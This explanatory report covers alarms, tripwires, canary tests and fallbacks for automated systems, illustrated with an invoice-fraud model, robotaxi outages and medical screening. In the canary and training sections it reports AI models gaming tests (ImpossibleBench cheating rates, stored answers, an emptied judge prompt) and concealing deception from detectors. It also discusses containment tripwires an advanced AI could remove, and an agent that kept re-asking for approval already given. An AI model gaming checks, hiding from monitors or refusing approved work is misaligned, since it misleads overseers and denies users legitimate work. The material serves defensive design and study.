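With the largest fine, the bank misses nothing, but the agency finds almost nothing in the reports. Abolishing fines wouldn't help, because the bank would then save 50 dollars for each report it didn't file. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* recommends lowering fines and charging the bank a fee for each report. In the example, a fee of just over 50 dollars would stop the bank from reporting the million least suspicious transactions, even with a fine of 10 million dollars. Stopping it from reporting the middle group as well would take a fee of about 9,950 dollars.

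The evidence from real banks is mixed. In the 2006 version of the paper, Takáts found the data consistent with the model. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authority then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may differ from the effect of a very high fine in the model because an inspection can teach a bank what to look for as well as put pressure on it.

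Reducing false reports may have a drawback too, because a rule that makes reports more accurate could leave criminals less worried about getting caught. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) shows in a theoretical model that a system can face a choice between accurate reporting and deterring money launderers.

The vendor of an invoice model can be in the bank's position. If its contract makes it pay for missed frauds while the customer pays the clerks who read the alarms, the vendor does best by setting the threshold so low that nearly everything triggers an alarm. A charge for each false alarm would work like Takáts's reporting fee. The customer should also be careful about judging the vendor by the number of alarms. ROOST makes this point about child-safety hotlines, where reports may rise because more companies have detection tools, even if abuse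 does not.

### An alarm that the reviewers had cancelled

A case from Baltimore County, Maryland, shows how an alarm can cause harm even after the right people have judged it false. In October 2025 the county's schools were using Omnilert, an AI system that looks for guns in security camera footage. One evening it flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of chips. The sequence of events comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025):

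- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent the alert for review.
- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police department liaison had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. Since it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 the first police officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

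Police pointed guns at the student and handcuffed him before they found the chips. Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance* reports that the principal had not seen the cancellation of the alert.

The review took about two minutes and reached the right answer. The problem came from the other people who received the alert. Omnilert also sends alerts and cancellations to administrators and staff who have no part in the review, and the district describes these notifications as for awareness only. But the principal could still act on an alert by picking up a phone. Once the alert had been passed on outside the software, the software couldn't cancel it. The need for review was also lost as the alert was passed on, and what was an unconfirmed alert at 7:04 had become a report of a person with a weapon by the time police arrived.

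Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said that the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). That may be true but little comfort, as with the Air France autopilot. Its designers seem to have assumed that people notified only for awareness would not act on the alert. The district could send such notifications only after the reviewers confirm a threat, which would delay word to the other staff by about two minutes in a real emergency. It could instead require anyone who passes on an alert to check its current status first. Either change would probably have kept the police away that evening.

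Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated whether the system had been biased, since the student is Black. The inspector general found no bias and concluded that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had set off the alert, The Baltimore Banner reported. The inspector general also called for more training with the technology. Training may help, but guns are rare in schools and cameras run all day, so most alerts will probably be false even if staff know the software well. A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School. Students moved elsewhere while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

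### Open and silent alarms

The Kenwood student learned about the alert only when the police arrived. Designers have to choose between an open alarm, which also notifies the person whose input set it off, and a silent one, which notifies only someone else.

Under United States money-laundering law, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may not tell anyone involved that it has done so. Many other countries have similar bans on "tipping off". A launderer who learned of the report could move the money, destroy records or change methods before investigators acted. The ban disadvantages honest customers, who can't explain an unusual payment if they don't know that anyone has questioned it.

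For the invoice model, the better choice depends on the likely cause. If a scan is too faint to read, the model should tell the supplier, who can send another copy within minutes. If the bank details look forged, telling the sender reveals which forgeries the detector can catch. The attackers in the previous section who adapted to a defense needed this kind of information, and an open alarm provides it after every attempt.

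Even without a message, the way the company responds to an alarm can reveal it. If the company holds every suspicious invoice for two days and pays the others at once, a fraudster can tell from the payment date whether a forgery raised suspicion. The company could avoid this by holding every first payment to a new account for the same two days. A language model whose only output is the text the user reads cannot send a silent alarm at all without a separate channel, because the user will see any warning it writes.

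OpenAI uses an open alarm in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, when someone tries to find child abuse material, a warning interrupts the attempt, explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can bring longer suspensions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. The warning is open because it is meant to change what the user does next, which a silent report can't do. It also shows the user which requests the system detects, but the suspension means that someone with a single account could test at most one detected request a day, and the longer penalties would soon stop even that. Someone with many accounts could learn faster.

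## Tripwires with responses fixed in advance

An alarm leaves the decision to whoever reads it. If the payment program sends money at a steady rate over an eight-hour day, about 2,100 payments go out in the ten minutes a clerk might need to read a warning and find someone who can stop them. A tripwire avoids this delay because the company sets its condition and response in advance, and the response needs nobody's approval.

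For example, the payment program could stop all payments if the same new bank account appears on the invoices of five established suppliers within a day. Five is only a threshold, and it has no effect until software attaches a response to it. The fraud team may also get an alarm, but payments stop even if nobody reads it. A guardrail, such as a filter for abusive messages, turns cases away every day in normal operation. A tripwire may also check every case, but it should fire perhaps once a year, when something is seriously wrong. The earlier rule that holds large first payments to new accounts fits the definition of a tripwire but works more like a guardrail, because new suppliers set it off all the time.

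### From advanced AI to a narrow model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one way to control an AI far more capable than people. According to a chapter summary by Katja Grace, *Superintelligence 13* (2014), developers would test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if its behavior, its abilities or the content of its reasoning crossed some boundary. They could add a honey pot, a tempting opportunity that would lead a badly motivated system to reveal itself. Grace notes that tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous AI, without making it safe to use.

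Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, distinguished two kinds of tripwire. A semantic tripwire fires on the content of a system's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire fires on how the program runs, such as a change to its own code. They recommended working on technical tripwires first, because nobody yet knew what algorithms an advanced AI would use. They also warned that an AI with full control of its hardware could remove its tripwires, so developers should put them behind a security boundary. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, instead used "tripwire" to mean an AI capability that would oblige a developer to have strong safeguards in place.

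An invoice model makes no plans, so a semantic tripwire would have nothing to detect, and the model won't try to disable anything. The danger comes from attackers and ordinary faults. Technical tripwires still apply to these. For example, the payment program could stop if the model's file differs from the version the company approved, which would reveal tampering or a botched update. The security boundary also matters, since an attacker who takes over the model's server can switch off any tripwire on the same machine. Grace's objection is weaker here because a company that stops a narrow model can often get the work done another way, so stalling may be all it needs.

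### Choosing the condition and the response

The condition should be rare in normal business because stopping all payments is expensive. Suppose a halt costs $50,000 in late fees and staff time, and a real attack would involve 60 forged invoices for $20,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. The halt pays for itself if the chance of a real attack is above 50,000/1,200,000, or about 4%. A tripwire that is wrong 19 times out of 20 would therefore still save money on average, but people may soon switch it off. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers could ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false positives, "to disastrous effect".

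The condition also has to be specific. Suppliers sometimes sell their unpaid invoices to a finance company, which collects the money in its own account. Five suppliers who sign up with the same finance company would set off the tripwire. The company paying the invoices can exempt that account after checking it by phone, but the tripwire then no longer covers it.

Blocking only the payments to the suspicious account would cost the company much less than stopping all payments. A full stop makes sense if the five changes suggest that someone has broken into the supplier records, because other accounts may then be false too. The company could hold the affected payments when two suppliers share a new account and stop all payments when five do. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) similarly recommends matching the response to the type and strength of the evidence.

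Choosing the response beforehand also spares people from having to decide with angry suppliers on the phone. The largest gain may be in speed. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain for robots that work near people. A slow reasoning model decides what the robot should do, then hands control to a faster model that moves it. With each handover, the reasoning model also writes a short program that checks for trouble, such as a person coming within 0.3 meters. If the program fires, the robot stops first, and the reasoning model then works out what to do next. On a physical robot, a check took 0.24 seconds on average and a decision by the reasoning model took 4.3 seconds. The robot completed 25 of 40 trials in which a person interfered, compared with 5 of 40 when the reasoning model could step in only after each action ended.

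### Keeping the tripwire independent

A tripwire shouldn't depend on the model it monitors. If the tripwire uses the account number that the invoice model reads from each page, an attacker who can make the model misread the number can avoid the tripwire. Taking the number from the payment instruction sent to the bank is safer, because the theft only works if the attacker's real account appears there.

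*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated software quality from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The second model replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder. The first model then returned no usable ratings, so the testing software filled in a 3 for each one. Since 3 was close to the reference average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the software adopted the empty instructions as an improvement. An independent check that stopped the process whenever ratings were missing would have prevented this. In Wahi's current design, fixed mechanical checks can reject a change that a language model has approved, and a language model can't overrule the rejection.

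The robots are a partial exception, because the reasoning model writes its own tripwires. This can work because the main danger is a person walking into the robot's path. The model also has to update the tripwire as the scene changes. In simulated kitchens, Chen and colleagues found that the robot avoided touching anyone in 81.3% of the scenes it could complete when nobody was there. If the model never changed its first tripwire, this fell to 61.3%, the same as without tripwires. But an attacker who can manipulate the reasoning model could get it to write a tripwire that never fires. In a payment system, where attacks are the main concern, people should write and update the tripwires.

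The company should also limit who can read the condition. Babcock and colleagues compare a semantic tripwire to an "assert" statement, a line of code that stops a program if something is not as expected, except that the program should be unable to read the tripwire. The invoice model sees only invoices, so the greater risk is that people will learn the condition. A dishonest clerk who knows that the limit is five suppliers can stop at four. The auditors and a few engineers need to know the number, but most of the accounts department doesn't.

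### Restarting and testing

After a halt, the invoices that caused it are still in the queue, so restarting the payment program could set off the tripwire again at once. In the robot system, the next tripwire receives the time and reason of the last firing, so it can ignore a person still standing nearby unless that person comes closer. The invoice company can phone the five suppliers. If they confirm the account, the company exempts it and restarts the program. If they don't, the company removes the forged invoices and restores the supplier records from the last copy known to be good.

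The payment program shouldn't restart by itself after a fixed time, because an attacker could wait for the restart. Restarting should also need approval from someone outside the team under pressure to pay. How to handle the waiting payments in the meantime is a separate problem.

A tripwire that fires once a year can be broken for months without anyone noticing, as happened with the AOA DISAGREE alert. Every month, the company could submit invoices from five dummy suppliers with the same test account and check that payments stop. Such tests should include subtle cases. In *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a quality check on automatically generated reports caught every obviously false item its developers planted, but at first it caught only a third of a subtler set, which included real events that had already ended.

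### Canary items

Some tripwires use a canary item, a test case designed so that a system's handling of it reveals cheating or tampering. Wahi ran software that repeatedly rewrote AI systems' prompts and kept the highest-scoring versions. On 47 contract-analysis cases, the system scored 100% because it had found stored copies of the answers. Without them, it scored 68.1% (32 cases).

An impossible-case canary, a test case whose stored answer is deliberately wrong, can detect this kind of cheating. A system that works out the answer itself should fail it. Each time the invoice company tests a new version of its model, it could include ten clear duplicates of bills it has already paid, with "pay" as the stored answer. A version that returns "pay" on many of them may have had access to the stored answers.

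Wahi warns that a triggered canary is an alarm and doesn't prove intentional cheating, since a coincidence, a badly built item or an unrelated software fault can also trigger one. Coincidences are common when a model has only two outputs. If an honest model wrongly approves 1% of duplicates, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of approving at least one of the ten and about a one in 9,000 chance of approving three or more. The company could therefore investigate after one approval and block the release after three. A clean result doesn't prove honesty either, because a model might use stolen answers on some cases but not on the canaries. Wahi also advises reporting canary results separately from accuracy, since including them would reward wrong answers.

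*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses the same idea to measure how often AI models cheat at programming. Zhong and colleagues changed the automated tests for each task to contradict its written instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so passing the tests meant cheating. GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software repairs. Some of the canaries were faulty. They removed 8.8% of the altered tests in that set because those tests passed with either the original correct solution or unchanged code, which would have made honest models look like cheats.

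On a second set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3, another OpenAI model, cheated 49% of the time. When the models could instead flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This is fairly direct evidence for letting a model abstain, since some of the cheating apparently happened because the models had no honest way to stop.

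Canaries can also protect the supplier records. The company can add a fictional supplier that nobody has reason to edit. If its bank details change, someone has tampered with the records or a program has altered them by mistake, and stopping payments is sensible in both cases.

### Training against a tripwire

*Public tripwires are no tripwires*, Jono's post on the forum LessWrong, argues that tripwires stop working once developers train models to avoid them. If developers train a model until a tool that looks for internal signs of deception finds none, the model may still be deceptive and just harder to read. Similarly, when a change to Wahi's prompt-rewriting software copied the preferred vocabulary of the language model judging its explanations, the share judged acceptable rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

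An invoice company could accidentally ruin a tripwire this way. Suppose payments stop whenever the model's average confidence drops sharply, and engineers tired of the interruptions retrain the model until payments no longer stop. The model may have just learned to report high confidence on everything.

Jono suggests that outside evaluators keep their tools secret and tell developers only that a model failed, not why. One commenter doubts that evaluators could fail a leading lab's model without strong regulation behind them. Even a pass or fail result gives the developer some information. If each retrained version has a 10% chance of passing with the problem still there, a developer who submits 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through.

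Another reply is to use conditions that training can't affect. The bank-account tripwire reads the payment instructions, so retraining can't hide an account number from it. This doesn't help with deception, where the evidence is inside the model, but many faults in a payment system leave evidence elsewhere.

Secrecy is a weaker defense for the company than for an AI laboratory. Babcock and colleagues argue that hiding tripwires from a contained AI is more feasible than keeping secrets in ordinary computer security, because researchers control everything the AI learns from. The company can't control what a fraudster learns from a former employee or by trial and error, so it should choose conditions that make an attack harder even when everyone knows them. A fraudster who knows the limit of five can forge invoices from only four suppliers per account. Redirecting payments meant for 60 suppliers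 in a day would then take 15 bank accounts instead of one.

### Tripwires in agent toolkits

The word "tripwire" has a looser meaning in toolkits for building AI agents. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can attach a guardrail, a function that checks a user's request, the agent's final output or a tool call. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that a failed check sets a value called tripwireTriggered to true, which halts the run with an error. This "tripwire" is only the stop signal of a filter that may reject requests routinely. In a separate OpenAI library, the checks run on every call to the model, and OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting that suppresses the stop so developers can handle violations themselves.

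A developer could still build a strict tripwire with these tools, but would have to account for their defaults and limits. In the Agents SDK, checks on requests run alongside the model unless the developer changes a setting, so an agent might send a payment before the check stops it. Request checks cover only the first agent in a chain, output checks cover only the last, and tool checks don't cover some built-in tools, including the one that runs system commands. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the real-world effect, which for invoices is the payment tool.

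Toolkits also differ in what they do when the check itself fails. Mastra's *Guardrails* (the documentation for another agent toolkit) and *Springdrift* (2026, on software for running agents over long periods) both describe systems that let the agent continue by default.

| System | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's guardrails library | Continues and reports that the tripwire did not fire; a strict mode raises an error |
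| Mastra | Most checks that use a language model log the failure and continue; a strict mode stops the request |
| *Springdrift* | Treats the check as inconclusive and warns the operator after three failures in a row |
| Chen and colleagues' robots | Stops the action and returns the error to the reasoning model |

OpenAI calls its default "fail-safe", although engineers normally use that term for a system that stops in a safe state when something breaks. If the invoice company's check lets payments through when it fails, an attacker can get past it by making it crash, perhaps with a malformed file. If payments stop instead, the same file can halt the business. For a check meant to prevent large thefts, stopping payments is usually better, as long as the failure also alerts someone who can fix the check.

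A check can also run without errors and still be wrong. The first example in *Guardrails* is meant to stop a customer-service agent from doing math homework, but its condition is reversed, so it lets homework questions through and blocks everything else. Running the example with the algebra question OpenAI supplies would reveal the mistake.

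## What happens after abstention when no human is waiting

When a payment program halts or withholds an answer, the invoice still needs a decision. The third premise in the case for abstention is that what happens next is better than the answer would have been. This is usually true if a competent person takes over at once. But when nobody is available, as can happen at two in the morning or when thousands of cases arrive together, the pipeline's software has to handle the case, and every option can harm someone. A held payment can leave a small supplier unable to pay its staff. If nobody reads an eye scan, the patient may go blind from a treatable disease. A driverless car that stops because its software abstains can block an ambulance.

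### Six fallbacks

| Fallback | Safe when | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative default, such as "do not pay" | The cautious answer does little harm and is easy to reverse | Valid bills go unpaid | The default harms more people than the errors it prevents |
| Second model | Its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's | Computing, plus its own errors | Both models misread the same page |
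| Request for better input | The sender can supply it in time | A delay and the sender's effort | The new scan is no better, or nobody replies |
| Quarantine for later review | Waiting does little harm and reviewers have time to spare | Staff time and a delay | The queue grows faster than the reviewers can clear it |
| Reduced service, such as paying only small routine bills | A simple rule can do part of the work safely | Everything else waits | Conditions change and the rule no longer fits |
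| Full stop | The system can stay stopped without danger | All work waits | Stopping is itself dangerous |

A conservative default can cost more than the errors it prevents. Suppose the invoice model withholds 2,000 invoices a day, 95% of them valid, and no clerk is available. By the earlier figures, paying an invalid invoice costs 200 dollars and refusing a valid one costs 30. Paying all 2,000 would cost 100 × 200 = 20,000 dollars, while refusing them all would cost 1,900 × 30 = 57,000. "Do not pay" is the cheaper default only if fewer than about 87% of the withheld invoices are valid. The company can estimate that share by having a clerk check a random sample. Large invoices need a separate default, because one large forgery can cost far more than 200 dollars.

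A second model helps most when it uses different evidence. If the first model abstained on a faint scan, a larger model may do little better with the same scan, but a program that reads the supplier's original electronic file might succeed. The second model will probably abstain on some cases too. If it settles 1,500 of the 2,000, the remaining 500 still need to be handled another way.

### A conservative default in Thai eye clinics

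Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors don't catch the damage early. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose reading could take up to 10 weeks. Google's model could return a result in under 10 minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the model in 11 Thai clinics.

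To keep its accuracy high, the model rejected photographs below a set quality as "ungradable". The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. The fallback was to refer patients with rejected images to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Most Thai patients with diabetes live 100 km or more from the hospitals where eye doctors usually work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses sometimes wasted time trying to retake or edit a rejected photograph, though a second attempt in the same light was unlikely to go better.

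*Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* explains that screening programs typically refer patients with ungradable images because half of them have significant eye disease. At that rate, referring 200 such patients would send 100 of them on an unnecessary trip, but treating their images as healthy would miss 100 who needed a doctor.

But that figure comes from other programs, and the Thai share may have been lower. Bad lighting spoils photographs of healthy and diseased eyes alike, but a cataract that clouds the picture is itself a reason to see a doctor. If the model reported why it rejected an image, a clinic could treat the two cases differently. Deciding that an image is ungradable is also partly a matter of judgment. In the study of eye care providers, the share of images called ungradable varied by reader from 3% to 27%.

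In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how the team changed the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of those patients being referred automatically. This saved patients unnecessary trips, but it used the time of the specialists whose shortage had made the model attractive.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) studied 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The model detected 91.4% of cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for those specialists, which suggests that its accuracy was not the main obstacle. Even so, 31.5% of the patients were referred for suspected disease, low vision or ungradable images, so programs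 that use such a model still need enough specialists to see them. According to Google, the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

### Asking for what is missing

A request for better input works best when it names the missing item. The informed abstention that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose for AI agents is meant to do this. Their June 2026 experiment used 144 simulated requests to agents that did personnel work or managed servers. In 120 of them the agent should have paused, usually because it lacked a required detail, confirmation of a system's state, or authority to act. In the other 24 the user had clearly approved the action. Seven models handled the requests under three conditions:

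- With no policy, the prompt told the agent to proceed efficiently and not delay.
- With a written instruction, the prompt asked the agent to avoid guessing and to make sure the user wanted any sensitive operation.
- With enforced checks, software intercepted each tool call and looked for missing details. It could also query a system's state up to five times, half a second apart. A separate copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether the user had approved the action.

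The table gives rounded results for four of the models. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous requests that ended in a block or a pause, and the second is the share of approved tasks that the agent completed.

| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Enforced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
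| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved tasks because it kept asking for approval that the user had already given. With enforced checks, it completed 22. By design, the checks also reported the missing condition every time they blocked an action, while Llama with no policy did so in about half of its refusals. Software can use the reported condition to choose the next step even when nobody is there to read an explanation.

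The table makes the comparison look cleaner than it is. The "no policy" prompt pushed agents to act, so it wasn't neutral. The prompt used with the enforced checks also included an instruction not to ask again once the user had confirmed, and that instruction, rather than the checks, may explain part of the recovery in completed tasks. Llama completed fewer approved tasks with the checks than without them. The 144 requests were variations on 24 originals, so the 24 approved tasks probably represent only about four different situations.

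The checks missed some hazardous requests. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute these misses to agents declining on their own before they called any tool. If so, those agents did no harm, but they left no structured record of why they stopped.

For the third premise, the main limitation is that the experiment stopped measuring at the pause, so it didn't test whether anyone supplied the missing detail, how long that took, or whether the task then turned out well. Two of the three remedies, asking the user and handing off, need a person. Only the limited check can settle a case when nobody is available, and if it finds nothing after five tries, it also ends in a handoff.

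### When the queue outgrows the clerks

Handing cases to people works only while they can keep up. Suppose the invoice model withholds 2% of its 100,000 invoices a day and the clerks can review 2,500. They handle the usual 2,000 with room for 500 more. Then a scanner fault raises the abstention rate to 10% for one day. The clerks receive 10,000 invoices, review 2,500 and leave 7,500. Once the rate is back to normal, they can reduce the backlog by only 500 a day, so clearing it takes 15 days. In general,

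days to clear = days of fault × (arrivals during the fault − capacity) / (capacity − normal arrivals)

A three-day fault would therefore take 45 days to clear. If the clerks work in order of arrival, an invoice withheld at the end of the one-day fault waits about three days. Adding up the backlog at the end of each day gives a total delay of 60,000 invoice-days. At three minutes per invoice, about three extra clerks would raise capacity by a fifth, to 3,000 a day. The backlog would then start at 7,000 and clear in seven days, and the total delay would fall by more than half, to 28,000 invoice-days.

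In their study of how much human review AI agents need, Chatrath and colleagues choose the review policy with the lowest average cost per case that meets a reliability target, then test it on new cases. But a company that withholds 2,000 invoices every day has the same average as one that withholds none for four days and 10,000 on the fifth, and only the second will have a backlog. A company should therefore also test its review policy on records from its worst days.

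Such days are more common than they would be if invoices were withheld independently, because abstentions often share a cause, such as a dirty scanner or a new template in popular billing software. If each invoice had an independent 2% chance of being withheld, the daily total would rarely differ from 2,000 by more than about 130, and capacity for 2,500 would be ample. The model is also a shared cause, since a hundred copies of it will all withhold the same invoices, whereas a hundred clerks would struggle with somewhat different ones. The event that causes the abstentions can also remove the fallback, as when a power cut stops the scanners and sends the clerks home.

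A shared cause can make recovery faster, though. If the company keeps the paper originals and records why the model withheld each invoice, it can rescan the affected pages once the scanner is fixed and run the model again. At the normal rate, the model would withhold only 150 of the 7,500 invoices, and the clerks could finish those the next day.

### A simple controller that takes over

Reduced service keeps part of a system running when its main model can't be trusted. Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a strict version of this called runtime assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine most of the time. A much simpler backup controller is simple enough for engineers to verify that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup if the machine is about to leave those conditions. The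 pattern is also known as the Simplex architecture, after work by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues.

Engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network, because safety depends on the monitor and the backup. But the monitor must switch while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the backup's only job is to brake a car. If the car travels at speed v, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a rate b, it needs a distance of

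d = v × t + v² / (2b)

A car traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h), with a half-second response and braking of 5 meters per second squared, needs 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 meters to stop. If the monitor doesn't switch to the backup until an obstacle is 20 meters away, the car will hit it at 10 meters per second, even if the backup works perfectly. Switching earlier is safer but causes more needless braking.

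For invoices, the backup could be a rule that pays only bills under 500 dollars whose amount and bank account match the supplier's last three bills. Engineers can test this rule far more thoroughly than a neural network. It would keep paying for phones and cleaning while larger or unusual bills waited. But the engineers would have verified only that the rule follows its conditions, so it could also keep paying for cleaning at an office the company had closed. Because some payments would still go out, people might take longer to notice that the main model had failed.

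The backup also has to be independent of the original fault. If both controllers rely on the same faulty distance sensor, neither will brake in time. A human can also be the backup, but engineers can't verify a person's response the way they verify a simple program. The crew of Air France 447 was surprised and not ready to take over.

### Where a car may stop

In automated driving, the fallback often ends with the vehicle stopped. SAE, an engineering standards body, calls this end state a minimal risk condition, which a vehicle should reach when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The right condition depends on the fault and the place. According to *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and turn on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might stop immediately.

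A car stopped in a traffic lane is the difficult case. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) proposes separating the attainable condition from the expected condition. The attainable condition is the safest the car can reach with its automation in its current state. The expected condition is what the car should reach if its automation is working, given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.

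If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may satisfy both definitions, because the car can't physically reach the shoulder. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors but the rest of the car still works, the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do, but the automation has still failed to reach the expected condition.

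Without this distinction, a poorly designed system could pass by definition. For example, a car that can only stop in its lane would always reach its "minimal risk condition". The distinction also separates SAE's level 3 automation, where a human must take over when the system can't continue, from level 4, where the system should reach a safe state by itself. Counting every held payment as safe can similarly hide failures in an invoice pipeline. Its designers could instead require that each held payment reach someone able to decide on it before the due date.

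### Robotaxis in a power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can cross, then wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

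Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, with no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or send them back to their depots.

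Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that fit the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

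At least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand, according to SFCTA. At least three obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had told the state regulator in January that stalled cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The number may be small, but the harm from blocking an ambulance doesn't depend on how many other cars kept moving.

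The fallback failed because one event made many cars request help at once. The cars' uncertainty was a small part of the problem, since they handled most dark signals and usually got help quickly on other days. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who had proposed the stricter definition of a safe stop, writes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that poor handling of a backlog can make delays spiral. Unlike a withheld invoice, which doesn't delay other invoices, a stopped car can trap the car behind it. Remote workers may therefore need to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in order.

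Smith also says that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it merely pauses in an active lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not, because it depends on a person to get it to safety. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it had per car. Without that ratio, the city can't work out how large a surge the company could handle.

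To speed up its response, Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. To reduce the number of requests, the company can also tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they don't need to ask for help at dark lights, a Waymo manager told the city (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Whether it is safe to skip these requests depends on how often remote workers had been correcting the cars, which Waymo's two accounts don't report. If the workers almost always approved, the checks mainly added delay, but if they sometimes kept a car from pulling out in front of a truck, removing the checks will shift some of the risk from stalled traffic to collisions.

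Better software won't help if the remote workers can't reach the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes its delays to the backlog. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure.

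A fault stopped robotaxis in Wuhan, China, without any power cut. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than a hundred cars run by the technology company Baidu froze, some on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. A suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. The doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. If the fault was in a system all the cars shared, a simple onboard backup that could drive each car to the nearest safe place without that system might have kept the road clear.

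## Misuse a specialized model can see, and whom it may tell

Fallbacks deal with cases a model might get wrong. A model can also give the right answer and still help someone do harm. Suppose a manager at the invoice company buys 27,000 dollars' worth of furniture for his own house. Any bill above 10,000 dollars needs a director's approval, so he asks the supplier for three invoices of 9,000 dollars each. All three match purchase orders he wrote himself, and the model returns "pay" each time with high confidence. Abstention doesn't help because the model is confident in its answer. To stop the fraud, it would have to refuse, but nothing on any single invoice shows harm.

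### What the input leaves out

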